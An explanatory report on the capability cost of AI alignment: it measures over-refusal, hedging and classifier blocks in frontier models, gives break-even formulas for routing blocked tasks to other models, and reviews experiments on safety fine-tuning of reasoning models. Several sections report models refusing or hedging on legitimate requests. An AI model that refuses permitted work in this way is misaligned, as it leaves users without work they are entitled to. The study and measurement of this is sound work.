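# The capability advantage of frontier AI models, the cost of their alignment, and the concentration of training compute

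## What alignment training does to a model, and the terms of the comparison

A large language model is a program that answers written requests with text or computer code. The most capable models come from a few companies, usually called frontier labs, which hold much of the world's AI computing power. These companies also restrict their models heavily. They train the models to decline some requests, and they use separate software to block others. A chemist or programmer who pays for such a model gets more ability than a weaker model offers, but loses part of it when the model refuses a legitimate request or hedges, or when the software blocks the request before it reaches the model.

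Two quantities describe this tradeoff. The *capability premium* is how much more success a practitioner has on their own tasks with a frontier model than with the best available alternative. The *interference cost* is the success they lose on legitimate tasks because of the model's alignment training or deployed safeguards, compared with the same model without them. Anyone with access to both models can estimate the premium, but the interference cost is harder to estimate because companies often don't release the unrestricted version of a model.

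Alignment means training a model to behave as people want it to. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the frontier lab Anthropic, describes the aim as a model that is "helpful, honest, and harmless".

### From raw text to a finished product

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters) processes text from across the internet and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Each wrong prediction leads to a small correction of the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which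 holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on model training, gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions in its training text tend to come in lists.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to turn its existing base model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts from a set of about 13,000. Supervised fine-tuning then made GPT-3 more likely to produce similar answers. Next, the contractors ranked competing outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and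 the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

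Newer models also learn from tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its step-by-step reasoning, was trained on supervised examples, then with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on a second round of examples drawn from its own best outputs, and then with more reinforcement learning. Verma finds the same basic sequence in Alibaba's Qwen3.

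None of these methods is specific to safety. The same fine-tuning can teach a model to answer a question or to refuse it, depending on which answers the contractors write and prefer. So "the same model without alignment" is ambiguous. It can mean the base model, which makes a poor assistant. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The phrase can also mean a model trained to be helpful but not trained to be harmless. That is the fairer baseline for a practitioner, who wants a working assistant either way, but experimenters have often used the base model, and the measured loss in capability depends on which baseline they use.

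The developer then builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such products often also filter what users send and what the model returns. According to an *International AI Safety Report* (2025) update, developers increasingly layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure matters less, a strategy known as defence-in-depth.

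### Three channels of interference

Changes to the weights are the least visible way alignment training affects a model's abilities. Training that changes how a model behaves also changes weights its other abilities depend on, and some of those abilities can get worse. French-to-English translation, for example, was one of the tasks on which InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3. Output can also become narrower. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, found that its trained models were less than a tenth as likely as plain ones to finish the sentence "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. Training for other purposes can also narrow output. Verma trained a model on checkable answers rather than human preferences, and its first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems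 it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

Through the second channel, learned refusals and hedging, a model may keep an ability but not give the user a straight answer. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. It then gave the right answer, that the pumpkin might be obliterated, as only one of several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the reward model learned to favor hedging in general.

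Refusals arise in a similar way, and Bai and colleagues explained why training can easily produce too many. Replying "I can't answer that" to a harmful prompt probably gets a very good score, and the model only has to learn which requests look harmful. Being helpful is much harder to learn. One of their earlier models was far along on harmlessness but undertrained on helpfulness, which they partly corrected by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Over-refusal is when a model declines a legitimate request that its developer's own policy would allow.

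The third channel lies outside the model. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests or outputs and can block them. If a biology teacher's question about viruses trips the classifier on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, the question goes to a fallback model, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* presents this loss of capability as a deliberate trade, made because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic's help pages, a classifier can also block an answer partway through, and the customer still pays for the text already produced.

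Developers can add or remove classifiers without retraining the model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, initially only to selected partners, alongside Fable 5, the public version. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release, reports that both models have alignment training, but Fable 5 also has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects.

### The "alignment tax" and its early measurements

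Lower ability in the weights, one part of the interference cost, is called the alignment tax or safety tax. Wiktionary traces the phrase "alignment tax" to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who spoke of the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this older sense, the tax includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance, as markovial and Dakara explain on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The narrower sense, a loss of measured ability in a language model, goes back to Askell and colleagues.

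The team tested a mild intervention. They took models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters and placed a long prompt before each task, consisting of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at all sizes, though changing the format of the questions affected scores far more. A prompt does not change a model's weights, but the team also trained models to behave as if the prompt were present, again with a small loss on Lambada. They did not try reinforcement learning, and they cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

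Ouyang and colleagues found such a tax a few months later. After preference training, InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a commonsense sentence completion test (HellaSwag) and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced the declines on all four and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but the other three stayed lower. Yet contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time on prompts like those OpenAI's customers sent, so for those customers the training was a large net gain. The tax also had little to do with refusals, since according to Bai and colleagues the InstructGPT recipe included no harmlessness training.

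Bai and colleagues did include it, and their result depended on model size. They reported "severe" taxes for small models. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on most tests when given only a question (zero-shot) and stayed level when the prompt included worked examples (few-shot). That pattern suggests that the training mostly taught large models to recognize what kind of answer was wanted, which worked examples would have shown them anyway. The team noted that the data may have favored large models, because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models.

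These three papers cover models much weaker than today's, none of which had the training in long step-by-step reasoning that leading models now get. The tax has reappeared in reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety fine-tuning cut one model's average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the training data. However, that model has only 7 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 against applying conclusions from small models to large ones.

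### Open weights, closed weights and units of compute

How much of the interference a user can undo depends on access to the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Meta's Llama 4. A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. Both kinds can have safeguards, but they are much easier to remove from an open-weight model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because users can retrain the model to drop its refusals and run it without any outside filter. Users may not be able to restore ability that fine-tuning has damaged, however. Open-weight models have also lagged behind the best closed models, by less than a year according to the same report.

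A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and the compute used to train a model is measured by the total number of FLOP. Ouyang and colleagues reported their figures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The reinforcement learning that made the largest InstructGPT took 60, or 1.6% as much. Alignment in 2022 took little compute compared with pretraining, so a shortage of chips would hardly have stopped a company from doing it. That ratio is out of date for post-training as a whole, which has since become a main source of capability gains.

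An H100-equivalent is instead a unit of capacity, equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. At its peak an H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the number format common in training, so one chip running at that rate for a day delivers about one petaflop/s-day. Real training runs achieve only part of that peak. A company's stock of H100-equivalents limits the FLOP it can perform in a given time, and it has to divide that capacity between training, experiments and serving customers.

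### Why comparing companies does not settle the matter

The companies with the most compute also apply the most safeguards, and this confounds any simple comparison. Suppose a frontier model would succeed on *F* percent of a practitioner's tasks with no interference and loses *I<sub>F</sub>* points to it, while a rival model would succeed on *R* percent and loses *I<sub>R</sub>*. A side-by-side trial measures

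(*F* − *I<sub>F</sub>*) − (*R* − *I<sub>R</sub>*) = (*F* − *R*) − (*I<sub>F</sub>* − *I<sub>R</sub>*).

A 10-point lead could reflect an underlying advantage of 10 points, if alignment affects both models' scores equally, or of 25 points, if heavier safeguards lower the leading model's score by 15 points more than its rival's. Even if stricter companies have more capable models, this does not show that alignment improves capability or leaves it unchanged, because those companies might also have advantages in chips, data and staff that outweigh any harm from alignment.

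The overlap arises because developers add safeguards as capability grows, since a more capable model can give more help with dangerous requests. Anthropic reroutes biology requests to Opus 5 because Opus 5 can give less help to someone with bad intentions.

An open-weight rival does not provide an unaligned baseline either, because open-weight models also get alignment training, though often less of it. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 83% of harmful or manipulative prompts on average, and s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model of the same size, to 38%. Developers also align their models to different aims. InstructGPT reflected the preferences of contractors who lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia and followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. A developer with other contractors and other rules would get a model that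 refuses different requests. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, found no single safety protocol in consistent use across frontier models, so outsiders cannot easily adjust for these differences. They recommend reporting capability, behaviour under safety tests and disclosure separately.

To isolate the effect of alignment, an experimenter has to hold the model fixed and change only the training or the safeguard. Outside researchers can do this with open-weight models, whose developers often publish the base version as well. With closed models, they usually depend on the comparisons the company chooses to release.

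## How much interference cancels a capability advantage

A practitioner choosing between two products only needs to know whether the frontier model, with its restrictions, still completes more of their tasks than the alternative. They can get a first answer from four numbers, without isolating the effect of alignment.

### The break-even refusal rate

Let *a* be the frontier model's success rate on the tasks it answers, and *r* the share of tasks that the model refuses or a classifier blocks. A fallback model attempts those refused or blocked tasks and succeeds on a share *f* of them. The alternative model's success rate on the whole workload is *b*. Because *a* already reflects any ability that alignment training removed from the weights, *r* covers only refusals and blocks.

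The frontier model answers a share 1 − *r* of the tasks and the fallback answers the rest, so together they succeed on

(1 − *r*)*a* + *rf*.

This equals *a* − *r*(*a* − *f*). Blocking therefore costs *r*(*a* − *f*), and the frontier model stays ahead as long as that loss is smaller than its advantage, *a* − *b*. If *a* is above both *b* and *f*, dividing by *a* − *f* gives the limit:

*r* < (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *f*).

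With no fallback, every blocked task fails. Then *f* is zero and the limit becomes 1 − *b*/*a*.

In an invented example, *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.70. With no fallback, the limit is 1 − 0.70/0.80, or 12.5%. A fallback with *f* = 0.60 raises the limit to 0.10/0.20, or 50%. The table shows the success rates at several refusal rates; the alternative alone always scores 70%. The last column is for a practitioner who sends blocked tasks to the alternative.

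| Share blocked (invented example) | No fallback | Fallback, *f* = 0.60 | Blocked tasks go to the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| 12.5% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| 30% | 56.0% | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

A little interference can cancel a small advantage. If *a* were 0.72 instead of 0.80, the limit with no fallback would be only 2.8%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both sides of the limit. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, and OpenAI's older GPT-5 scored 96.0% overall. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions, which exceeded the limit of 0.6%. On harder specialist questions, the scores were 66.1% and 54.6%, which raised the limit to 17.4%. Fable 5 refused 12.4% of these questions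 and stayed ahead.

If *f* is at least as high as *b*, the frontier model outperforms the alternative at any *r* below 1, because every task goes to a model at least as good as the alternative and some go to a better one. A company whose second-best model matches the competition can therefore block a large share of tasks and still outperform it. The company's customers still lose *r*(*a* − *f*) compared with using the same model without blocks, so outperforming the alternative does not show that the interference is small.

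Which limit applies depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic automatically switches to another model in its own apps, but customers of its programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API and logged 1,945 refusals from Fable 5, and no other model answered any of those requests.

*r* is a share of tasks, not of requests, which matters because one refusal can end a whole chain of steps, as *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out about automated protein design. If each step had an independent 1% chance of triggering a block, a 20-step task would run into one 18% of the time, enough to cancel the ten-point advantage in the example if there is no fallback. Real blocks cluster by subject, though. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on 89 command-line tasks, and all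 98 trials that drew a safety intervention from a provider were on the same 16 tasks. Many practitioners probably have an *r* near zero, while some in fields such as cybersecurity have one far above any published average.

### Sending only the blocked tasks elsewhere

Someone with access to both models doesn't have to pick one. They can use the frontier model by default and send only the blocked tasks to the alternative, which yields

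(1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*.

Routing blocked tasks to the alternative model beats using the alternative alone at any *r* below 1, and it beats the developer's own fallback whenever *b* is above *f*. Each blocked task now loses only the difference between the two models. In the example, blocking 12.5% of tasks lowers the score by 10 points with no fallback and by 1.25 points with routing, so routing recovers 87.5% of the loss. That share is *b*/*a*, so it is highest when the two models are close. A small advantage is easy to cancel for someone who uses only one model, but someone who can route to a second model recovers nearly all of the loss.

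The practitioner's software first has to detect the block. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier's refusal returns the same status code as a successful answer, so monitoring that counts errors misses it. Software can instead check a separate field that gives the reason the answer stopped. Refusals that a model writes as ordinary text are harder to detect. In one protein-design task run by Davidovich and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had already replaced Fable 5 when it refused in this way, and the routing software detected nothing to retry.

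A block in the middle of a long task can also mean losing context. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model started software repair tasks and a weaker model from the same company took over partway. When the weaker model received the full record of the earlier work, the Claude pair kept 50% of the stronger model's advantage and the GPT pair kept 79%. When it received only the edited files, they kept 28% and 53%. So a block partway through need not waste the earlier work if the record survives. These switches were planned, however, and a classifier might remove the stronger model at the step where it is most needed.

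If a classifier stops an answer that is streaming to the user, Anthropic's fallback model gets the text written so far but not the first model's reasoning. If the answer wasn't streaming, the fallback model starts that answer from scratch.

Switching back to the frontier model afterwards does not fully restore the advantage either. Ganz and colleagues found that a stronger model that inherited a weaker model's full record recovered less than half of it. Anthropic advises developers to keep a conversation on the fallback model once it has switched, and its API keeps a record of the switch for about an hour. The fallback then also answers later requests that the frontier model would have accepted, which makes the effective *r* higher than the share of requests the classifier blocked.

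These effects can be hard to spot and don't always go in the same direction. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, changed the model only for the last turn of a conversation. Success on an instruction-following test changed by −8 to +13 percentage points, depending on which two models were paired. They recommend recording which model wrote each turn.

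Falling back to a second model also adds delay and work. The user has to wait for the first model to decline before the second attempt begins. The second model has its own usage limits, and if it is overloaded, Anthropic's API returns the refusal. Developers also have to set up the fallback separately for every part of their software that calls a model. Someone using a chat window may only need to paste the question into another app, but a company running thousands of automated tasks has to do engineering work.

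### Blocked tasks are not a random sample

The first formula is exact if *a* is measured on the tasks the frontier model answered, *f* on those it did not, and *b* on all of them. Practitioners rarely have these figures and are likely to use overall benchmark scores, which works only if the blocked tasks resemble the rest.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a more general version for any pair of models in which the first hands some tasks to the second. If *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> are the two models' error rates on the whole workload, the pair's error rate is

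(1 − *r*)*e*<sub>1</sub> + *re*<sub>2</sub> + Cov(*D*, *E*<sub>2</sub>) − Cov(*D*, *E*<sub>1</sub>).

Here *D* is 1 for a transferred task, *E*<sub>1</sub> is 1 for a task the first model would get wrong, and *E*<sub>2</sub> is 1 for a task the second model would get wrong. Each is 0 otherwise. The covariance, Cov, is positive if a model would err more often on the transferred tasks than on the others, and zero if the transferred tasks are a random sample.

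Zellinger and Thomson studied cheap models that pass on questions they are unsure about. The cheap model would often get those questions wrong, so the last term lowers the pair's error rate. A safety classifier instead blocks tasks by subject, and may block ones the frontier model would have found easy. On MedQA, Okonkwo and colleagues found that 83% of the questions Fable 5 missed, mostly by refusing, were ones that all three other models in the test got right. In such cases, routing works better than the simple formula predicts because the alternative model does better on the blocked tasks than it does overall.

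Scoring a model only on the tasks it answers can also make it look better than it is. Suppose a frontier model refuses the hardest fifth of the tasks and scores 80% on the rest. The alternative scores 78% on those same tasks and 38% on the hard ones, for 70% overall. The frontier model leads by two points on the tasks both answered, but comparing 80% with 70% makes the lead look like ten. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, counts refusals as failures and warns against comparing models by their success on only the items they answered.

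Alternative models also refuse some tasks, so the figure for *b* should include their refusals. The gain from routing depends on how far those refusals overlap with the frontier model's. If the alternative refuses a share *s* of the tasks the frontier model blocked, and succeeds on a share *b* of those it accepts, routing yields only (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*(1 − *s*)*b*. The overlap can range from negligible to total, since Weidener and colleagues measured refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models on identical biology prompts. They also found that DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's models tended to refuse different prompts. Every Claude model that Davidovich and colleagues tested refused the protein-design task, so switching among them could not help. No other company's safeguards intervened on that task. A backup from a different company is therefore probably the safer choice.

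### Refusals, errors and the value of a task

So far every task has counted equally. If some matter more, *r* should be the blocked share of the total value. A model might block only 5% of a security analyst's requests, but those requests might make up 30% of the value of their work. With no fallback, using 30% instead of 5% for *r* changes the result in the example from a clear gain to a clear loss.

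A refusal is usually less bad than a wrong answer, because someone who sees a refusal can go elsewhere, while someone who doesn't notice an error may act on it. The formula also ignores this difference. Zellinger and Thomson account for it by putting a price on each kind of failure. A task then costs the model's fee, plus a price for each second of delay, plus *λ<sub>E</sub>* if the answer is wrong or *λ<sub>A</sub>* if the model declines to answer.

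Leave out fees and delay, and suppose there is no fallback and the alternative never refuses. The frontier model's expected cost per task is *rλ<sub>A</sub>* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)*λ<sub>E</sub>*, and the alternative's is (1 − *b*)*λ<sub>E</sub>*. As long as a refusal costs more than the frontier model's average answer, the frontier model is cheaper when

*r* < *λ<sub>E</sub>*(*a* − *b*) / (*λ<sub>A</sub>* − *λ<sub>E</sub>*(1 − *a*)).

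If the two prices are equal, this reduces to the old limit of 1 − *b*/*a*. In another invented example, an unnoticed error costs $50 and a visible refusal costs $20, the price of having a person do the task. With *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.70, the limit rises from 12.5% to 50%.

This only helps if the refusal is visible. A weakened answer that the user accepts as complete counts as an error and costs $50. Weidener and colleagues classed 15.8% of all responses as partial compliance, in which the model addressed the task but hedged and left out something substantial. A yes-or-no count of refusals would miss these. The hedging was explicit, so an expert might notice the gap, but an automated pipeline could easily pass the answer along.

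Putting a price on errors is the hard part. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson estimated about $333 per error by combining the average malpractice payout with the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. That leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the true figure is surely much higher.

### Adding the price per successful task

Frontier models usually cost more to run, so a practitioner may also want to know what each success costs. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates this by dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. A model that costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.25 per success, and the cost per success is infinite for a model that never succeeds.

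They interpret the result as the expected cost of trying until the model answers correctly, which assumes that attempts are independent. Zellinger and Thomson object that a model that fails a question once may well keep failing it. Refusals make the problem worse. Anthropic warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. For a whole workload, dividing total spending by the number of successes is safer because it requires no assumption about retries. Spending should include the fallback's fees and any charge for the refusal itself. Anthropic charges for refusals in biology even when they come before any output, but not for those in cybersecurity.

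However, price per success can stay the same even when refusals remove most of a model's lead. Suppose the frontier model in the example costs $1.00 per task and the alternative $0.20. If the frontier model refuses 10% of tasks, with no charge and no fallback, its spending and its successes both fall by a tenth, so its price per success stays at $1.25. But its lead over the alternative shrinks from ten percentage points to two, and the extra spending per additional success rises from $8 to $35.

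Real price differences can be larger than in this example. On the tasks that Davidovich and colleagues ran, the price per success works out to about $4.50 for Fable 5, $0.61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.39 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

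## Controlled experiments: the same model before and after safety training

The break-even formulas did not separate the alignment tax from the frontier model's success rate, which already includes it. To measure the tax, researchers test a model, give it safety training, and test it again, so differences in developer, pretraining or compute can't explain a change in its scores. But each result applies to one model and one training recipe, and the choice of recipe strongly affects the measured tax.

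### The Safety Tax experiment

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had made it by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked solutions to problems, which removed much of the effect of Qwen's original safety training. s1.1-32B is a fairly good stand-in for a model trained only to be helpful, because it is a working assistant and it gave harmful answers to 60% of harmful questions.

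The team fine-tuned all of the model's weights on one of two safety datasets, each with 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, every harmful request is followed by the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. In SafeChain, several paragraphs of reasoning about the request come before the refusal. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips.

The team then measured accuracy on AIME24 (30 problems from a US mathematics competition), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 competition problems). To measure harmfulness, they asked 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset and used a separate model to judge the answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

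| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct (before reasoning training) | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (before safety training) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy by 31 points. The model then scored lower on all three tests than the Qwen model it came from, so ten minutes of safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added.

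SafeChain lowered the model's score by only seven points and roughly halved its harmful answers. Some of that loss could be chance, since the model got only three fewer problems right on AIME24 and 14 fewer questions right on GPQA. In one of the paper's examples, s1.1-32B correctly worked out "the f word in Spanish" before safety training, but after SafeChain it neither refused nor found the word.

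Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of both by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by just one point, but the model's harmful answers only fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain did worse on LIMO-32B, where accuracy fell by eight points and harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

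The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is less certain. Xie and colleagues, whose team included Huang, later trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes. GPQA accuracy again fell to about 35%, but MATH500 accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 74.4%, compared with a drop to 48.8% in the first experiment. The two teams scored answers differently, which may account for part of the gap. The 31-point drop attributed to safety training is not a reliable estimate for other models.

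### Why accuracy falls

One explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites earlier skills. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compared the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model before and after ordinary safety fine-tuning and found that, in most layers, they had changed along the equivalent of 40 to 100 independent directions. Earlier research suggests that refusal depends on only one or a few directions, so most of the change was probably unnecessary and could damage the weights that reasoning relies on.

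They tested this idea with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns only a small correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, *α* sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions it can use. With *r* = 1 and the DirectRefusal data, models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters became about as safe as with full fine-tuning. Their accuracy in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the original, with slight drops in a few cases and gains in others. Both methods used the same training data, so this is good evidence that unrestricted weight changes cause much of the damage.

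Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the safety data. Developers of safety datasets usually take the examples from another model, so fine-tuning teaches the target model an unfamiliar way of writing along with the refusals. As Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on more DirectRefusal examples, its answers to MATH500 problems drifted further from the original model's, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. This correlation is weak evidence, because a model that starts getting problems wrong will write different answers whatever the cause. In a more convincing test, they kept the number of examples at 600 and had s1.1-7B rewrite a growing share of them in its own words. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewriting to 66.4% when the model had rewritten all of them.

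These two explanations are compatible. Unfamiliar text requires larger changes to the weights, and LoRA limits how much damage those changes can do.

A third possibility is that the model learns to stop reasoning early. Every thought in DirectRefusal is one line long, and it did far more damage than SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the model wrote on the benchmark problems, so this remains a conjecture. Longer safety reasoning also does not always prevent this damage. Xie and colleagues tested R1-ACT, a dataset in which the model works through the request, its harmfulness and the response in turn, and average accuracy still fell from 57.8% to 21.1%.

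They also noticed that the trained models kept repeating stock phrases from the safety data, and suggested that this explains why so few words in the MATH500 answers matched the original model's. If a model starts a geometry problem by writing that it should not answer, some of the "lost reasoning ability" is over-refusal, and the accuracy scores do not separate the two. Over-refusal is probably easier to train away than missing knowledge is to restore.

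### Training methods that reduce the loss

Before reasoning models became common, Lin and colleagues proposed averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment. This keeps more of the model's ability but loses some of the alignment. Newer methods change the training data or the training process.

Xie and colleagues turned their rewriting test into a method called distribution-grounded refinement (DGR). The target model rephrases each safety example, and a filter removes rewrites that ramble or comment on the task instead of rephrasing the example. The table compares DGR with other training methods. Capability and safety scores are average percentages on each team's own tests, so only rows from the same team and model size are comparable.

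| Training | Model | Capability, before → after | Safety, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 57.8 → 18.5 | 38.3 → 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal with DGR | s1.1-7B | 57.8 → 48.7 | 38.3 → 96.3 |
| DirectRefusal with DGR and QLoRA | s1.1-7B | 57.8 → 59.2 | 38.3 → 98.7 |
| DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | 68.4 → 47.0 | 27.6 → 97.0 |
| DirectRefusal with DGR | s1.1-32B | 68.4 → 60.1 | 27.6 → 93.9 |
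| SAVeR² (described below) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |

With full fine-tuning, DGR recovered about three quarters of the loss in the smaller model and three fifths in the larger one, and safety fell by about three points. It helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, raising accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

Combining DGR with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory, removed the loss of accuracy entirely. QLoRA without DGR also preserved accuracy, but apparently only because the model had learned nothing, since its scores on all three refusal tests were identical to the untrained model's. Xue and Mirzasoleiman had taught refusals with LoRA on the same dataset, so the training settings probably caused the failure.

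Reinforcement learning is another way to avoid the mismatch, because the model learns from answers it has written itself. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on STAR-1 with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning made the model safer and left its AIME24 accuracy about level, but noticeably lowered its GPQA accuracy. Reinforcement learning also made it safer, and slightly raised its AIME24 accuracy. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a variant that takes less compute, in which the model generates its own safety examples once and then undergoes ordinary fine-tuning.

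Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combined reinforcement learning with an explicit protection for reasoning. At each step, the safety examples call for one change to the weights, *g<sub>s</sub>*, and a set of mathematics, coding and general problems calls for another, *g<sub>r</sub>*. If the product *g<sub>s</sub>* · *g<sub>r</sub>* is negative, the two changes partly oppose each other, and following *g<sub>s</sub>* would hurt reasoning. The method then replaces *g<sub>s</sub>* with

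*g<sub>s</sub>*′ = *g<sub>s</sub>* − min(0, *g<sub>s</sub>* · *g<sub>r</sub>*) *g<sub>r</sub>* / |*g<sub>r</sub>*|²,

which removes only the opposing part. If the changes don't conflict, the minimum is zero and *g<sub>s</sub>* stays as it was. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, using small reference datasets to estimate which directions to protect. The guarantee is limited. It holds exactly only for very small steps, and it covers only skills that the reasoning problems exercise.

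Average capability hardly changed in models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, moving by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points respectively. But the 7-billion-parameter model got worse at programming, with its score on the LiveCodeBench coding test falling from 39.8% to 33.7%. The projection accounts for only part of the preserved capability. When Sun and colleagues left it out, MATH500 accuracy was 2.5 points lower and LiveCodeBench 1.2 points lower.

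These benchmarks also don't measure over-refusal, because mathematics problems rarely look dangerous. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests across three tests. After SAVeR² it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the training included harmless examples that look harmful. The safety scores behind the table's last row match those of the 47.7% version. So the model that kept almost all of its reasoning ability seems to be one that refused nearly half of these harmless requests, and a practitioner who makes similar requests would have lost far more than 0.7 points.

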